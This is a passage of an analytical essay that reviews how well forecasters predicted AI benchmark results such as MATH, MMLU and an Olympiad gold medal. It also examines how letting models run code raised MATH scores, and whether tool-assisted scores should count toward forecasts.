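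*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this ranking in arguing that such track records should help decide whose longer-term forecasts to trust. The ranking is very weak evidence for that purpose. Steinhardt called his forecasts and those of Metaculus well calibrated, but he acknowledged that he was judging from only two questions. A forecaster whose 50% intervals are much too wide or too narrow can easily get two results near the middle.

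Metaculus forecasts look less accurate in a larger sample. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a series that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. On average the crowd did only slightly better than a flat distribution over the possible values. Its mean log score relative to that distribution was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers, so across all 69 questions it showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. Prieto warns that nobody else had checked the analysis thoroughly.

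The Metaculus crowd also did not improve its 2023 MATH forecast as the date approached. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the final median was 76.3%, up from 74% in July 2022, and half of the probability lay between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result, 69.6%, was just below that range. The final MMLU forecast was much closer, with a median of 86.6%, 0.2 points from the result, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. But GPT-4's score had been public since March 2023, so late forecasters mainly had to decide whether anyone would beat it by June.

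### Metaculus forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The July 2022 forecasts for later dates are a better test. The Metaculus median for MATH was 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. By August 2023, the median for 2024 had risen to 88.9%, even though the 2023 result was lower than the crowd expected. One possible reason is that the ineligible verifier result had shown how much choosing better among a model's answers could raise its score.

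The separate Metaculus question on the best MATH score before 2025 opened in December 2021, when the record was 6.9%, and resolved at 94.8%. The crowd's last median was 95.05%, with half of the probability between 92.9% and 97.2%. This closing forecast also shows little foresight, because OpenAI's o1 model had already scored about 95% in September 2024.

If Metaculus applies the same standards to both questions, the June 2025 record must also be at least 94.8%, because a record can't fall. In that case, the crowd's July 2022 median of 88% was at least 6.8 points too low, a much smaller error than that of Hypermind's 2021 median, which was 52% for the same date. The difference in points understates the crowd's error, because a few points near the maximum cover a large share of the remaining problems. A model that scores 94.8% fails about 5 problems in 100, compared with 12 for a model that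 scores 88%. Metaculus closed the June 2025 question to forecasts on 29 June 2025 and scheduled its resolution for two months later.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process in four stages, with rewards both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In 2025 the organisers reported on the first 38 questions to resolve. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives these probabilities for the AI outcomes:

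| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The summary does not define "probability of the outcome" for a benchmark score. It most naturally means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, or 100% minus the result's percentile, since a smooth distribution gives any exact score a probability of zero. For example, the experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. A normal distribution fitted to these two points has a standard deviation of about 9 points and puts the chance of scoring about 87% or more at 21.4%. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the equivalent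 would be the probability they gave to 2025 or earlier.

On this reading, the benchmark misses were much milder than those of 2021. The MATH result fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecasts and the 91st of the superforecasters', inside a 90% interval for both groups. The MMLU result fell at the 75th and 93rd. Steinhardt was right to rank the experts higher, but the MMLU score did not exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome to which Metaculus had given an even chance. All three benchmark results were above both groups' medians, which suggests a common bias, although the three misses were not independent.

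Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had nearly identical accuracy, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology this made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

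Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a careful forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 rare events and none occurs. Her Brier score on each is 0.05², or 0.0025, while a rule that always predicts no change scores a perfect 0. She loses to the rule even though she may be better calibrated. If one of the 20 events had happened, as her forecasts implied on average, she would have narrowly beaten the rule, with a total score of 0.95 against 1.00.

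The same rules may not work for AI benchmarks. In October 2022 the no-change rule would have predicted 50.3% on MATH for 2024, worse than either group's forecast. Extending Steinhardt's rate of 2.9 points a month in a straight line would have put the score above 100% by the end of 2023. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

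### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad result was the tournament's largest surprise about AI. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top high-school students six problems over two days, each worth 7 points, and requires full proofs. Superforecasters had given AI about a 1 in 43 chance of winning gold by 2025, and experts had given it about a 1 in 12 chance.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was also sceptical. In February 2022 he gave a 4% chance to an AI system solving the hardest problem at an Olympiad by 2025. His forecast is not directly comparable to a forecast of a gold medal, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem. In 2025 the gold cutoff was 35 of 42 points, equal to five complete solutions. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that the AI systems that reached gold that year all failed on problem 6.

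Forecasters with much newer information were still unsure in 2025 whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes proofs in a formal language, had solved four of the six problems in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. The best general language models could solve two of six at the similar US olympiad in 2025. On Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the chance of gold by the end of 2025 had risen to about 85% early that year but stood at 45% in July.

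After the result, a forum post argued that people could have seen it coming. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. OpenAI's o3 model could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. The post adds the three months since o3's release to an assumed six months by which companies' internal models are ahead of public ones, and assumes that task length doubles every three months in mathematics:

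20 × 2^(9/3) = 160 minutes

Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the post concludes that gold was not unlikely. A reply objected that it is easy to adjust such a calculation once the answer is known. The objection is fair because the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed six months. The calculation gives only 40 minutes without them. Even if they are included, using METR's more usual doubling time of about four months gives 95 minutes, just above the 90 needed. METR's tasks were also mostly in software, and there is no strong reason to expect a minute of programming to be as hard for a model as a minute of olympiad mathematics.

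OpenAI said that its model achieved its gold-level score without tools or internet access, working in two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do. Google DeepMind said that its model, which also scored 35 points, wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the same time limit, unlike AlphaProof the year before.

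## What code execution did to mathematics scores

The scores that resolved the 2022 and 2023 forecasting questions about MATH came from models that worked only in text. In the same years, other researchers let models write and run programs, and some of their results were far above the official record. In August 2022, when the record was 50.3%, *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported 81.1% on a small sample of MATH problems.

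With code execution, a model writes a program as text, and the harness runs it, usually with a Python interpreter. In the simplest set-up, whatever the program prints is the final answer. In others, the harness sends the output back to the model, which can continue its solution or write another program.

### How code raises a score

The most obvious benefit of code execution is exact arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that a model with 90% accuracy on each addition has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right. An interpreter gets all 50 right. This benefit shrinks as models improve, since a model with 99% accuracy would have about a 61% chance of getting all 50 right.

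Code also lets a model do symbolic algebra with SymPy, a Python package that can solve equations, factor expressions and find derivatives exactly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an interest rate is the solution of a cubic equation. The model got the rate wrong when it worked in text, but when it wrote a program, it only had to set up the equation and call SymPy. Other problems have so few cases that a program can try them all, and the model doesn't need to find a clever argument.

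If the model sees its program's output, it can also check an answer. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of finding the smallest positive integer *x* for which 100,000,000/*x*⁴ is less than 1. The model calculated that the fourth root of 100,000,000 is 100 and proposed 100. It then tested 100 in the inequality, the program printed "False", and the model corrected its answer to 101.

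Error messages help in a similar way. When the model tried to turn 0.545454… into a fraction, its program stopped with an error at an invalid subtraction. The model rewrote that step and reached 6/11. A program can also give a wrong answer without an error message. In another problem, a bus comes every 20 minutes from 5:13, and Jerry arrives at 8:35. The model's first program gave a waiting time of −311 minutes, and the model rejected this as impossible. Its next two attempts gave 331, and the fourth gave the correct answer, 18. The arithmetic is easy to do in one's head, so running code helped here by exposing bad reasoning.

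### One problem solved two ways

Drori and colleagues quote a problem from MATH that shows how code can change what a question tests. The problem is to find how many four-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9 are divisible by 11.

The problem can be solved by argument. If the digits are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the number is divisible by 11 exactly when (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *d*) is a multiple of 11. The two sums add up to 9, so their difference lies between −9 and 9, and the only multiple of 11 in that range is 0. Each sum would then have to be 4.5, which is impossible because the digits are whole numbers, so the answer is 0.

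A short program gets the same answer by testing all 9,000 four-digit numbers:

```
count = 0
for n in range(1000, 10000):
    digits = [int(d) for d in str(n)]
    if sum(digits) == 9 and n % 11 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

Solving the problem by argument tests whether the solver knows the divisibility rule for 11 and notices the contradiction, whereas a solver who writes a program only needs to know what "divisible" means, read two conditions correctly, and write them in Python.

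If the digits had to add up to 11 instead, the programmer would change one number and get 8. The argument would need a new step, because the difference could now be 11. That leaves eight numbers, from 2090 to 9020, whose second and fourth digits are zero. If the original question were about twenty-digit numbers, the argument would work unchanged, but a program that tested a billion numbers a second would take almost 3,000 years.

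A faulty program that never counts anything would also print 0, and MATH's grader would mark it correct.

### Programs for university courses

Drori and colleagues tested Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on text and then on program code. They drew 25 questions at random from each of seven university courses, six at MIT and one at Columbia. They put a short instruction before each question, such as a request to write a program using SymPy, and ran the program Codex wrote. Codex solved 71% of the 175 questions this way.

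For each question that Codex had failed, the researchers added the most similar question it had solved, along with its program, to the prompt and tried again. If the new attempts failed, they added further examples, up to five. This raised the total to 81%.

Drori and colleagues applied the same method to 90 MATH problems, 15 from each of six subjects. Codex solved 72.2% without examples and 81.1% with them, which they present as a rise from a previous best of 8.8%. But the 95% interval around 72.2% runs from about 62% to 80%. They also left out geometry, which was one of the weakest subjects for a later model that could run code. Google's Minerva team set aside what was probably an earlier version of this work as hard to compare.

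Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a critique two weeks after the paper appeared. *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (Davis, 2022) argues that the earlier paper's title credits the neural network with work that SymPy does. Codex translates the question into calls to SymPy, which programmers built by hand, drawing on sixty years of work on computer algebra. Davis considered this translation very difficult and the results remarkable. His claim that SymPy finds the solution in every case is slightly too strong, since Drori and colleagues show a probability question that Codex answered by simulation.

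One of Davis's examples also doesn't fit this claim. The question is whether an infinite series converges. Codex's program calls SymPy, discards the result, and prints that the series converges. The answer is correct, but it came from the model rather than the calculation.

Davis also objected to the choice of questions and the grading. The 81% covers only questions that have no images and don't require a proof, not university mathematics as a whole. One question asked for a derivative using the definition of a derivative, which tests whether a student can carry out the limit. The program used SymPy's built-in differentiation instead, and Drori and colleagues still counted the answer as correct.

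His most serious objection was about the second round of attempts. He suspected that the system used the correct answers stored with the questions to detect that its first attempt had failed. If so, he thought the results with examples should be discarded or carry "a very large asterisk". The paper's description of its method supports his suspicion, because Drori and colleagues write that they added another example "if the generated code does not output the correct answer". The 81% is therefore the share of questions that Codex solved in up to six attempts, when the answer key was used to determine whether to try again.

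Such retries can raise a score considerably even if the model learns nothing from the examples. Suppose a model first fails 29% of the questions, then has an 8% chance of solving each one on each of five retries. It would solve about a third of those questions and gain 10 points, as much as Codex gained on the university courses. The scores of 71% and 72.2% weren't raised by retries, so they are better evidence of what Codex could do.

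These results still don't show how much the code itself contributed. GPT-3, working in text, solved between 25.5% and 42.2% of the same 90 MATH problems, depending on the prompt. But GPT-3 and Codex were trained differently, so any difference in their scores could come from the model, the tool, or both.

### The same model with and without programs

In papers from November 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (*PAL*) and Chen and colleagues described nearly the same method, which they had developed independently. The prompt contains a few solved examples in which each solution is a program. The model then writes a program for the new question, and an interpreter runs it. Both teams compared this method with prompting the same model to reason step by step in text, but neither tested it on MATH.

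| Benchmark | Model | Text (%) | Program (%) | Gain (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Codex | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM8K, vote over 40 answers | Codex | 78.0 | 80.4 | 2.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM-Hard | Codex | 23.1 | 61.2 | 38.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Codex | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 | Chen and colleagues |
| AQuA | Codex | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 | Chen and colleagues |
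| FinQA | Codex | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 | Chen and colleagues |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 97.2 | 5.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| AQuA | GPT-4 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 12.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| FinQA | GPT-4 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 15.8 | Chen and colleagues |

AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and FinQA contains questions about companies' financial reports. Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard from GSM8K's grade-school word problems by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

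The gain from code depends heavily on the numbers in the questions. About half of the numbers in GSM8K are integers from 0 to 8, so exact arithmetic helps little there. Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of text solutions to GSM8K questions and their harder GSM-Hard versions. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, so the main problem on GSM-Hard was calculation. But arithmetic errors can't explain why the score with programs also fell by 11 points between the two benchmarks.

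Majority voting reduces the gain from code. On GSM8K, programs added 6.4 points when Codex gave one answer but only 2.4 when it took a majority vote over 40 answers. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain of 2.0 points after voting. This is probably because voting already removes many of the random arithmetic errors that an interpreter would prevent. A forecaster who added the usual gains from code and voting together would therefore predict too high a score.

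Programs also do more than a calculator. Steinhardt considered a calculator when he forecast MATH scores in July 2022. Chen and colleagues tested one by having it correct the equations in Codex's text solutions. It raised the GSM8K score by 2.3 points, compared with 8.5 for programs, and didn't raise the AQuA score. The calculator missed some calculations in the text, so its results probably understate the value of exact arithmetic. On AQuA, programs helped most with equations, symbolic problems, repeated steps and counting.

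Part of the benefit comes from how the program lays out the solution. When Chen and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with *a*, *b* and *c*, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. When Codex had to write one final equation instead of a series of steps, the score was 45.8%. Variable names don't affect how the interpreter runs the program, so they must help the model keep track of the problem.

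But writing the solution as a program isn't enough without an interpreter to run it. Gao and colleagues also had Codex write a program and then state its result without running it, and it scored only 23.2%. Codex reached 65.6% without tools when it could work through the calculations in text, so the lower figure shouldn't be used as its score without tools.

Writing programs can lower a model's score if the model is bad at it. Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, scored higher on GSM8K when it reasoned in text, while its two successors scored higher when they wrote programs.

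An interpreter also can't correct a misread question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, another set of financial questions, and found that the program used the wrong values in 47%, the wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. Davis reviewed several approaches, including program-writing, in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023) and concluded that no existing system could reliably solve word problems that combine elementary knowledge with common sense.

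### GPT-4 Code Interpreter on MATH

In 2023 OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 called Code Interpreter, which could write code, see the output, reason further in text and then write more code. The methods of Gao and Chen usually ran the program only once, after the model had finished writing it.

Zhou and colleagues tested Code Interpreter on MATH in August 2023. It scored 69.7% with one answer per problem, compared with 42.2% for ordinary GPT-4. They then asked it to check its answers with code, sampled 16 solutions per problem and chose among them by a weighted vote, which raised the score to 84.3%.

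The weights depend on the result of the model's own check. Each solution *i* ends with an answer *aᵢ* and a check result *vᵢ*, which is true, false or uncertain. The score of a candidate answer *a* is

Score(*a*) = Σᵥ *w*ᵥ × #{*i* : *aᵢ* = *a* and *vᵢ* = *v*}

Here, # is the number of solutions that satisfy the condition, *w*ᵥ is the weight for check result *v*, and the sum runs over the three possible results. The method selects the answer with the highest score. If all three weights are 1, the method is an ordinary majority vote.

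Zhou and colleagues illustrate the formula with a question about the 39th decimal digit of 1/19, using weights of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0.2 for false. Six of ten solutions give the digit 5, but only one of them passes its check, one is uncertain and four fail. The other four give 2, with three passes and one uncertain result. The scores are

Score(5) = 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3

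Score(2) = 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.5

A majority vote would have chosen 5, but the weighted vote chooses the correct answer, 2. The method works because a passed check is strong evidence that an answer is right. About 96% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 73.5% of all answers.

### How much of the rise came from code

Zhou and colleagues also ran Code Interpreter with prompts that limited its use of code. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) published a conference version of the paper under the same title, which adds scores for ordinary majority voting. Together these results show how the score rose step by step:

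| Instructions to Code Interpreter | MATH score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Use no code | 60.80 | |
| Use one block of code | 67.58 | +6.78 |
| No restriction | 69.69 | +2.11 |
| Work in small steps and check the answer with code | 73.54 | +3.85 |
| The same, with a majority vote over 16 solutions | 83.54 | +10.00 |
| The same, with a weighted vote | 84.32 | +0.78 |

Code Interpreter scored 8.9 points higher when it could use code freely than when it was told not to. That is about a third of the 27.5-point gap between GPT-4 (42.2%) and Code Interpreter (69.7%). The other 18.6 points are the difference between the two models' scores when both used little or no code. Prompting probably explains some of this difference, since other researchers had already raised GPT-4's score to 50.4% and 53.9% without code by changing the prompt. OpenAI may also have changed the model when it built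 Code Interpreter.

The 8.9 figure is approximate. The model occasionally ran code on hard problems when told not to, which makes the measured effect slightly too small. But if OpenAI had trained it to rely on code, the model may have done unusually badly without code, which would make the measured effect too large.

Most of the 8.9 points came from the first block of code. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows what further blocks can add. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and whose least common multiple is 126. Their product must be 756. With no code, the model listed pairs with that product but misjudged which had the smallest sum, and answered 57, from 21 and 36. With one block, it searched all the pairs but left out the condition that 6 must divide both numbers, and answered 55, from 27 and 28. With free use of code,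 it calculated the product first, then searched only multiples of 6, and found the correct answer, 60.

The 3.85-point gain for checking is harder to interpret, because the prompt also told the model to use code in every small step. But checking seems to help only when it is done with code. When Zhou and colleagues asked the model to check its answers in words, its score fell slightly, to 69.3%. Code-based checking added 8.4 points in number theory, where candidate answers are often easy to test, but only 0.6 in geometry.

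Letting the model run code had much less effect on GSM8K, where Code Interpreter scored 92.9% and GPT-4 scored 92.0% in text. Chen and colleagues got 97.2% from GPT-4 by putting example programs in the prompt. Scores "with code" on the same benchmark can therefore differ depending on how the prompt asks the model to use code.

### Why "53.9% to 84.3%" does not measure the effect of tools

The abstract of the 2023 version describes the result as a rise from 53.9% to 84.3% on MATH. Another team obtained the lower score using GPT-4 without code, giving the model its earlier answers as hints. The two results differ in model version, prompt, use of code and number of solutions per problem.

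Code Interpreter, when told not to use code, already scored 6.9 of the 30.4 points above the other team's result. Using code normally added 8.9 points, and the prompt for code-based checking added 3.9. The remaining 10.8 came from sampling 16 solutions and voting. Code accounts for about 42% of the rise if the whole checking gain counts as an effect of code, and 29% if none of it does. The abstract of the 2024 version leaves out the two numbers.

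Even this division depends on the order of the steps. Zhou and colleagues didn't report a vote over 16 solutions without code, so their results don't show how much code adds once a model is already voting. On GSM8K, voting cut the gain from code by more than half. If the same happened on MATH, a model that voted without code could have come closer to 84.3% than the table suggests.

Zhou and colleagues call 53.9% the previous state of the art, but OpenAI's researchers had already set the official record of 69.6% without using code. Zhou and colleagues' score of 84.3% was 14.7 points above that record. It could settle a forecast only if the forecast's rules allow code. Models without tools, such as OpenAI's o1, later passed all of these scores.

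## Whether a score obtained with code should count

Steinhardt's review of the 2023 forecasts used 69.6% as the official result on MATH. A reader soon pointed out in the comments on *AI forecasting two years in* that GPT-4 Code Interpreter had since reached 84.3%, with the help of programs it wrote and ran. Another commenter replied that this score wouldn't count, because many mathematics competitions disqualify contestants who use calculators or scripts. A reader questioned that reasoning, since nothing in the text of the Metaculus question seemed to exclude scores obtained with code.

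The commenter who wanted to exclude code probably helped create the MATH dataset, because they wrote that "we" had collected the human scores on it. The commenter may have been Dan Hendrycks, the MATH paper's lead author, who had given much the same reason for a no-calculator rule in 2022.

### The case against counting code

Many MATH problems come from the AMC and the AIME, two rounds of the US high-school math competition. Both forbid calculators, and the commenter argued that the problem writers assumed contestants wouldn't have one. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can often try all thousand and print the one that works. In the commenter's view, the score then shows whether the model can set up a simple script, and "loses nearly all the signal" about problem-solving.

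For example, one AIME problem asks for the largest whole number *n* for which *n*³ + 100 is divisible by *n* + 10. A contestant can rewrite the expression:

*n*³ + 100 = (*n* + 10)(*n*² − 10*n* + 100) − 900

The product is always divisible by *n* + 10, so *n* + 10 must also divide 900, and the largest possible *n* is 890. A programmer can skip the algebra, test every *n* from 0 to 999 and print the last one that works, which is also 890. This search doesn't rule out a larger *n*, but it doesn't need to, because AIME answers never exceed 999.

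*Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (2025) raises a similar concern about research on models that write programs. Researchers mostly check whether the program's output is correct, but a program can get the right answer by exhaustive search or from memorised information, without applying any mathematical rules.

The claim about lost signal seems too strong for MATH as a whole. Code Interpreter scored only 8.9 points higher when it could run code freely than when prompted not to, and even with code it failed three problems in ten. If a simple script were enough for most of the problems, it should have done much better.

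Forbidding code also doesn't guarantee that a score reflects insight. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes xAI's model as state of the art at "grinding out" solutions to medium-hard competition problems, and as tending towards low-level calculation. A model that can write out thousands of steps can work through many cases in text, which takes longer than running a script but requires no more cleverness.

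The commenter also argued that the students who tried MATH problems had no calculators. With a Python interpreter, the olympiad medallist might have avoided his two arithmetic errors and scored 100% instead of 90%, so comparing his score with a model's 84.3% would favour the model.

It is a good argument that code shouldn't count because the students didn't have it, but the same argument rules out majority voting. The students had an hour for 20 problems and gave one answer to each. Minerva wrote 64 solutions per problem for its 50.3%, and Code Interpreter wrote 16 for its 84.3%.

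The commenter applied the argument consistently to MMLU, where a calculator would be fine because many of the exams that its questions come from allow one.

### The case for counting it

One reader thought scores obtained with calculators should count because people track benchmark scores partly to anticipate what AI systems will be able to do, including dangerous things. Nobody can make a system safe by assuming that it won't use symbolic logic. OpenAI was already offering GPT-4 with an interpreter attached, and testing it with the interpreter switched off would show little about what that product could do in mathematics.

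Another objection was that the boundary between a model and its tools is arbitrary. The interpreter runs on the same hardware as the model, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, could in theory be trained to contain an exact calculator in its parameters. Such a model could do the same arithmetic as one that calls Python, yet a no-calculator rule would accept the first model's score and reject the second's, only because of where the calculation happened.

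The commenter replied that the distinction is clear enough in practice, since an exam that forbids calculators doesn't forbid mental arithmetic, even though the human brain is also a computing machine. This seems right, because a tester knows whether the harness runs programs without needing a theory of what happens inside the model. But the reply doesn't answer the objection about purpose, because a rule that is easy to apply can still exclude what a forecaster wants to know about.

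### Which score suits which forecast

Much of this disagreement goes away once the forecaster says what the forecast is for. A forecaster who wants to know how quickly training improves a model's own reasoning needs scores without tools. These scores can also be compared with earlier ones, since the models that scored 6.9%, 50.3% and 69.6% on MATH all worked in text.

If she wants to know when AI will match people, the model should have the same aids that people had. On MATH this again means no calculator, but on other benchmarks people can have a lot of equipment. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. According to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, humans and AI agents both start with a working solution, a machine with one to six powerful processors and a way to score their own progress. Taking code away from the AI agents would make the comparison with people less fair.

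Forecasts about jobs, products or misuse need a third kind of score, which measures the whole system people will use, including its tools, at a realistic cost. This score is a poor guide to progress in training because it can rise when a developer improves the harness without changing the model.

The reader who questioned the exclusion seems to have been right about what the 2023 Metaculus question allowed. Steinhardt says the forecasts were about the highest credible accuracy of "any ML system", and his rules did not mention calculators. The commenter inferred the restriction from a comment under an older Metaculus question and conceded that it might not apply to the newer one.

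### How other questions handled tools

Metaculus lists Matthew Barnett as the author of the older question, on the best MATH score before 2025. The 2023 commenter said that a comment from early 2022 had specified the no-calculator rule for that question. Forecasters could easily miss a rule given in a comment, and in August 2023 one who had read only the question might have taken 84.3% as the current record instead of ignoring that score. The rule made little difference in the end, because OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% without tools a few months before the deadline.

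Barnett wrote a no-calculator rule into the terms of a public bet that he and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* was a response to a claim that AI systems might well become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. The milestones included a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher at close to human speed, and a score above 90% on MATH "using a no-calculator rule".

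The terms excluded calculators and programs that run scripts. The stated reason came from Hendrycks, who had said that contestants who can run scripts rarely need cleverness. Results that broke the rules in a benchmark's original paper didn't count either.

Some readers disliked the no-calculator rule. One saw little practical point in it, since an advanced AI would be able to call a calculator. Another thought the rule was clear for a single large neural network but not for AI in general. For instance, if developers had built a language model and an algebra program as one system, the bettors would have had to decide whether the algebra program was a tool or part of the system.

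Two people took the bet. One staked $500 against $500 for 2026, and the other staked $1,500 against $500 for 2030. Barnett had relied on descriptions of MATH as a hard set of competition problems. When Google announced Minerva that summer, he downloaded MATH and looked through the problems. He found that many only required putting numbers into a formula, and that Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator, could solve some of them. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

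The no-calculator rule, which stopped anyone from reaching the milestone with scripts, didn't decide the bet, because even the 84.3% scored with code was below the required 90%. Barnett conceded because he expected to lose, and he had written earlier that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. He blamed the choice of milestones, since MATH was easier than he had believed. In a retrospective, he estimated that about 80% of its problems needed no sophisticated mathematical intuition, so a model could pass 90% with only basic competence at competition mathematics.

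His estimate is also relevant to the 2023 dispute. If most of MATH is routine, an interpreter mainly does some of the arithmetic on those problems, so allowing it loses little evidence of cleverness. The argument against code is much stronger for the fifth of the problems that aren't routine.

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked in its survey of forecasts for 2025 what the best score on FrontierMath would be by the end of the year. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that matches the survey question, sets out the rules. They allow tools and any harness on two conditions. The system must have no "systematic unfair advantage" over the people who provide the human baseline, such as internet access that they lacked. The computing must also cost no more than the wages of a person who could do the task equally well.

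Under the cost condition, the system may spend $1,000 on a problem that would take a mathematician ten hours at $100 an hour. That amount buys more computation each year as prices fall, so the limit loosens even if the rule doesn't change. Whether the fairness condition allows a Python interpreter depends on what the human mathematicians could use.

The rules bar a system from submitting many answers and getting credit if any is correct, since mathematicians have to settle on one. They seem to allow a majority vote, because the system then submits one answer without knowing whether it is right.

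OpenAI reported a score of 32% for its o3-mini model using Python and the company's own harness, and traders on Manifold disagreed about whether it should count. One trader said the score was more than double Epoch AI's result for the same model and was useless for comparisons. He compared the set-up to sitting a university entrance exam with unlimited time, internet access and ten attempts. Another replied that a more generous set-up isn't cheating as long as the system never sees the correct answers, and that whole AI systems matter more than the models inside them.

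The second trader's position fits the rules better, since the rules explicitly allow tools and harnesses. But he could only guess how OpenAI's harness worked, and thought it probably made dozens of attempts and compared them. Without knowing what the harness did or what it cost, neither trader could check whether the score met AI Digest's conditions. A ban on tools is cruder but requires less information from the developer.

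Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, on which 293 people made forecasts, covered the same benchmark as AI Digest's question and had almost the same deadline. The page lists "tool use is not allowed" among the reasons to expect a lower probability. If this describes the criteria correctly, a score obtained with tools could have counted for AI Digest but not for Metaculus.

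The difference didn't matter in this case. Metaculus resolved the question as No, and the survey's result was only 40.7% even with tools allowed, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The rule on tools matters less for a yes-or-no question whose threshold is far from the result than for a question that asks for the exact score.

### One forecast and two possible results

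The MATH question for June 2023 shows how much the rule can matter when forecasters have to predict the score itself. The final Metaculus forecast had a median of 76.3% and quartiles of 70.71% and 79.53%. The official result of 69.6% was just below the lower quartile, and the 84.3% with code would have been well above the upper one. The comparison is hypothetical, because Zhou and colleagues published the 84.3% score in August, after the 30 June deadline, so it couldn't have counted under any rule about tools.

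Quartiles alone don't give the percentile of a result outside them, so the percentiles in the table depend on an assumed shape for the forecast distribution. A normal distribution with the same distance between its quartiles has a standard deviation of (79.53 − 70.71)/1.349, or about 6.5 points. But the forecast's lower quartile was 5.6 points from the median and its upper quartile only 3.2, so the last column uses a standard deviation of 8.3 points below the median and 4.8 above it.

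| Result | Distance from median (points) | Percentile, symmetric curve | Percentile, lopsided curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6%, without code | −6.7 | 15th | 21st |
| 84.3%, with code | +8.0 | 89th | 95th |

The crowd's forecast would be somewhat too optimistic about AI progress under one rule and too pessimistic by a similar amount under the other. Neither result would be as surprising as the one in 2022. But the choice of rule would determine whether this forecast was included in a count of how often forecasters underestimate AI.

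A forecaster who doesn't know which rule will apply should allow for the likely score under each rule, rather than centre her forecast between them. Suppose she expects about 70% without code and 84% with it, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, and thinks the two rules equally likely. Her forecast should have two peaks, with only about a 9% chance of a score between 74% and 80%. A single normal distribution with the same mean and overall spread would put 31% there. If the result is exactly 70% or 84%, the forecast with two peaks gets a log score about 0.7 better.

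## The jump on FrontierMath, from o3 in 2024 to saturation in 2026

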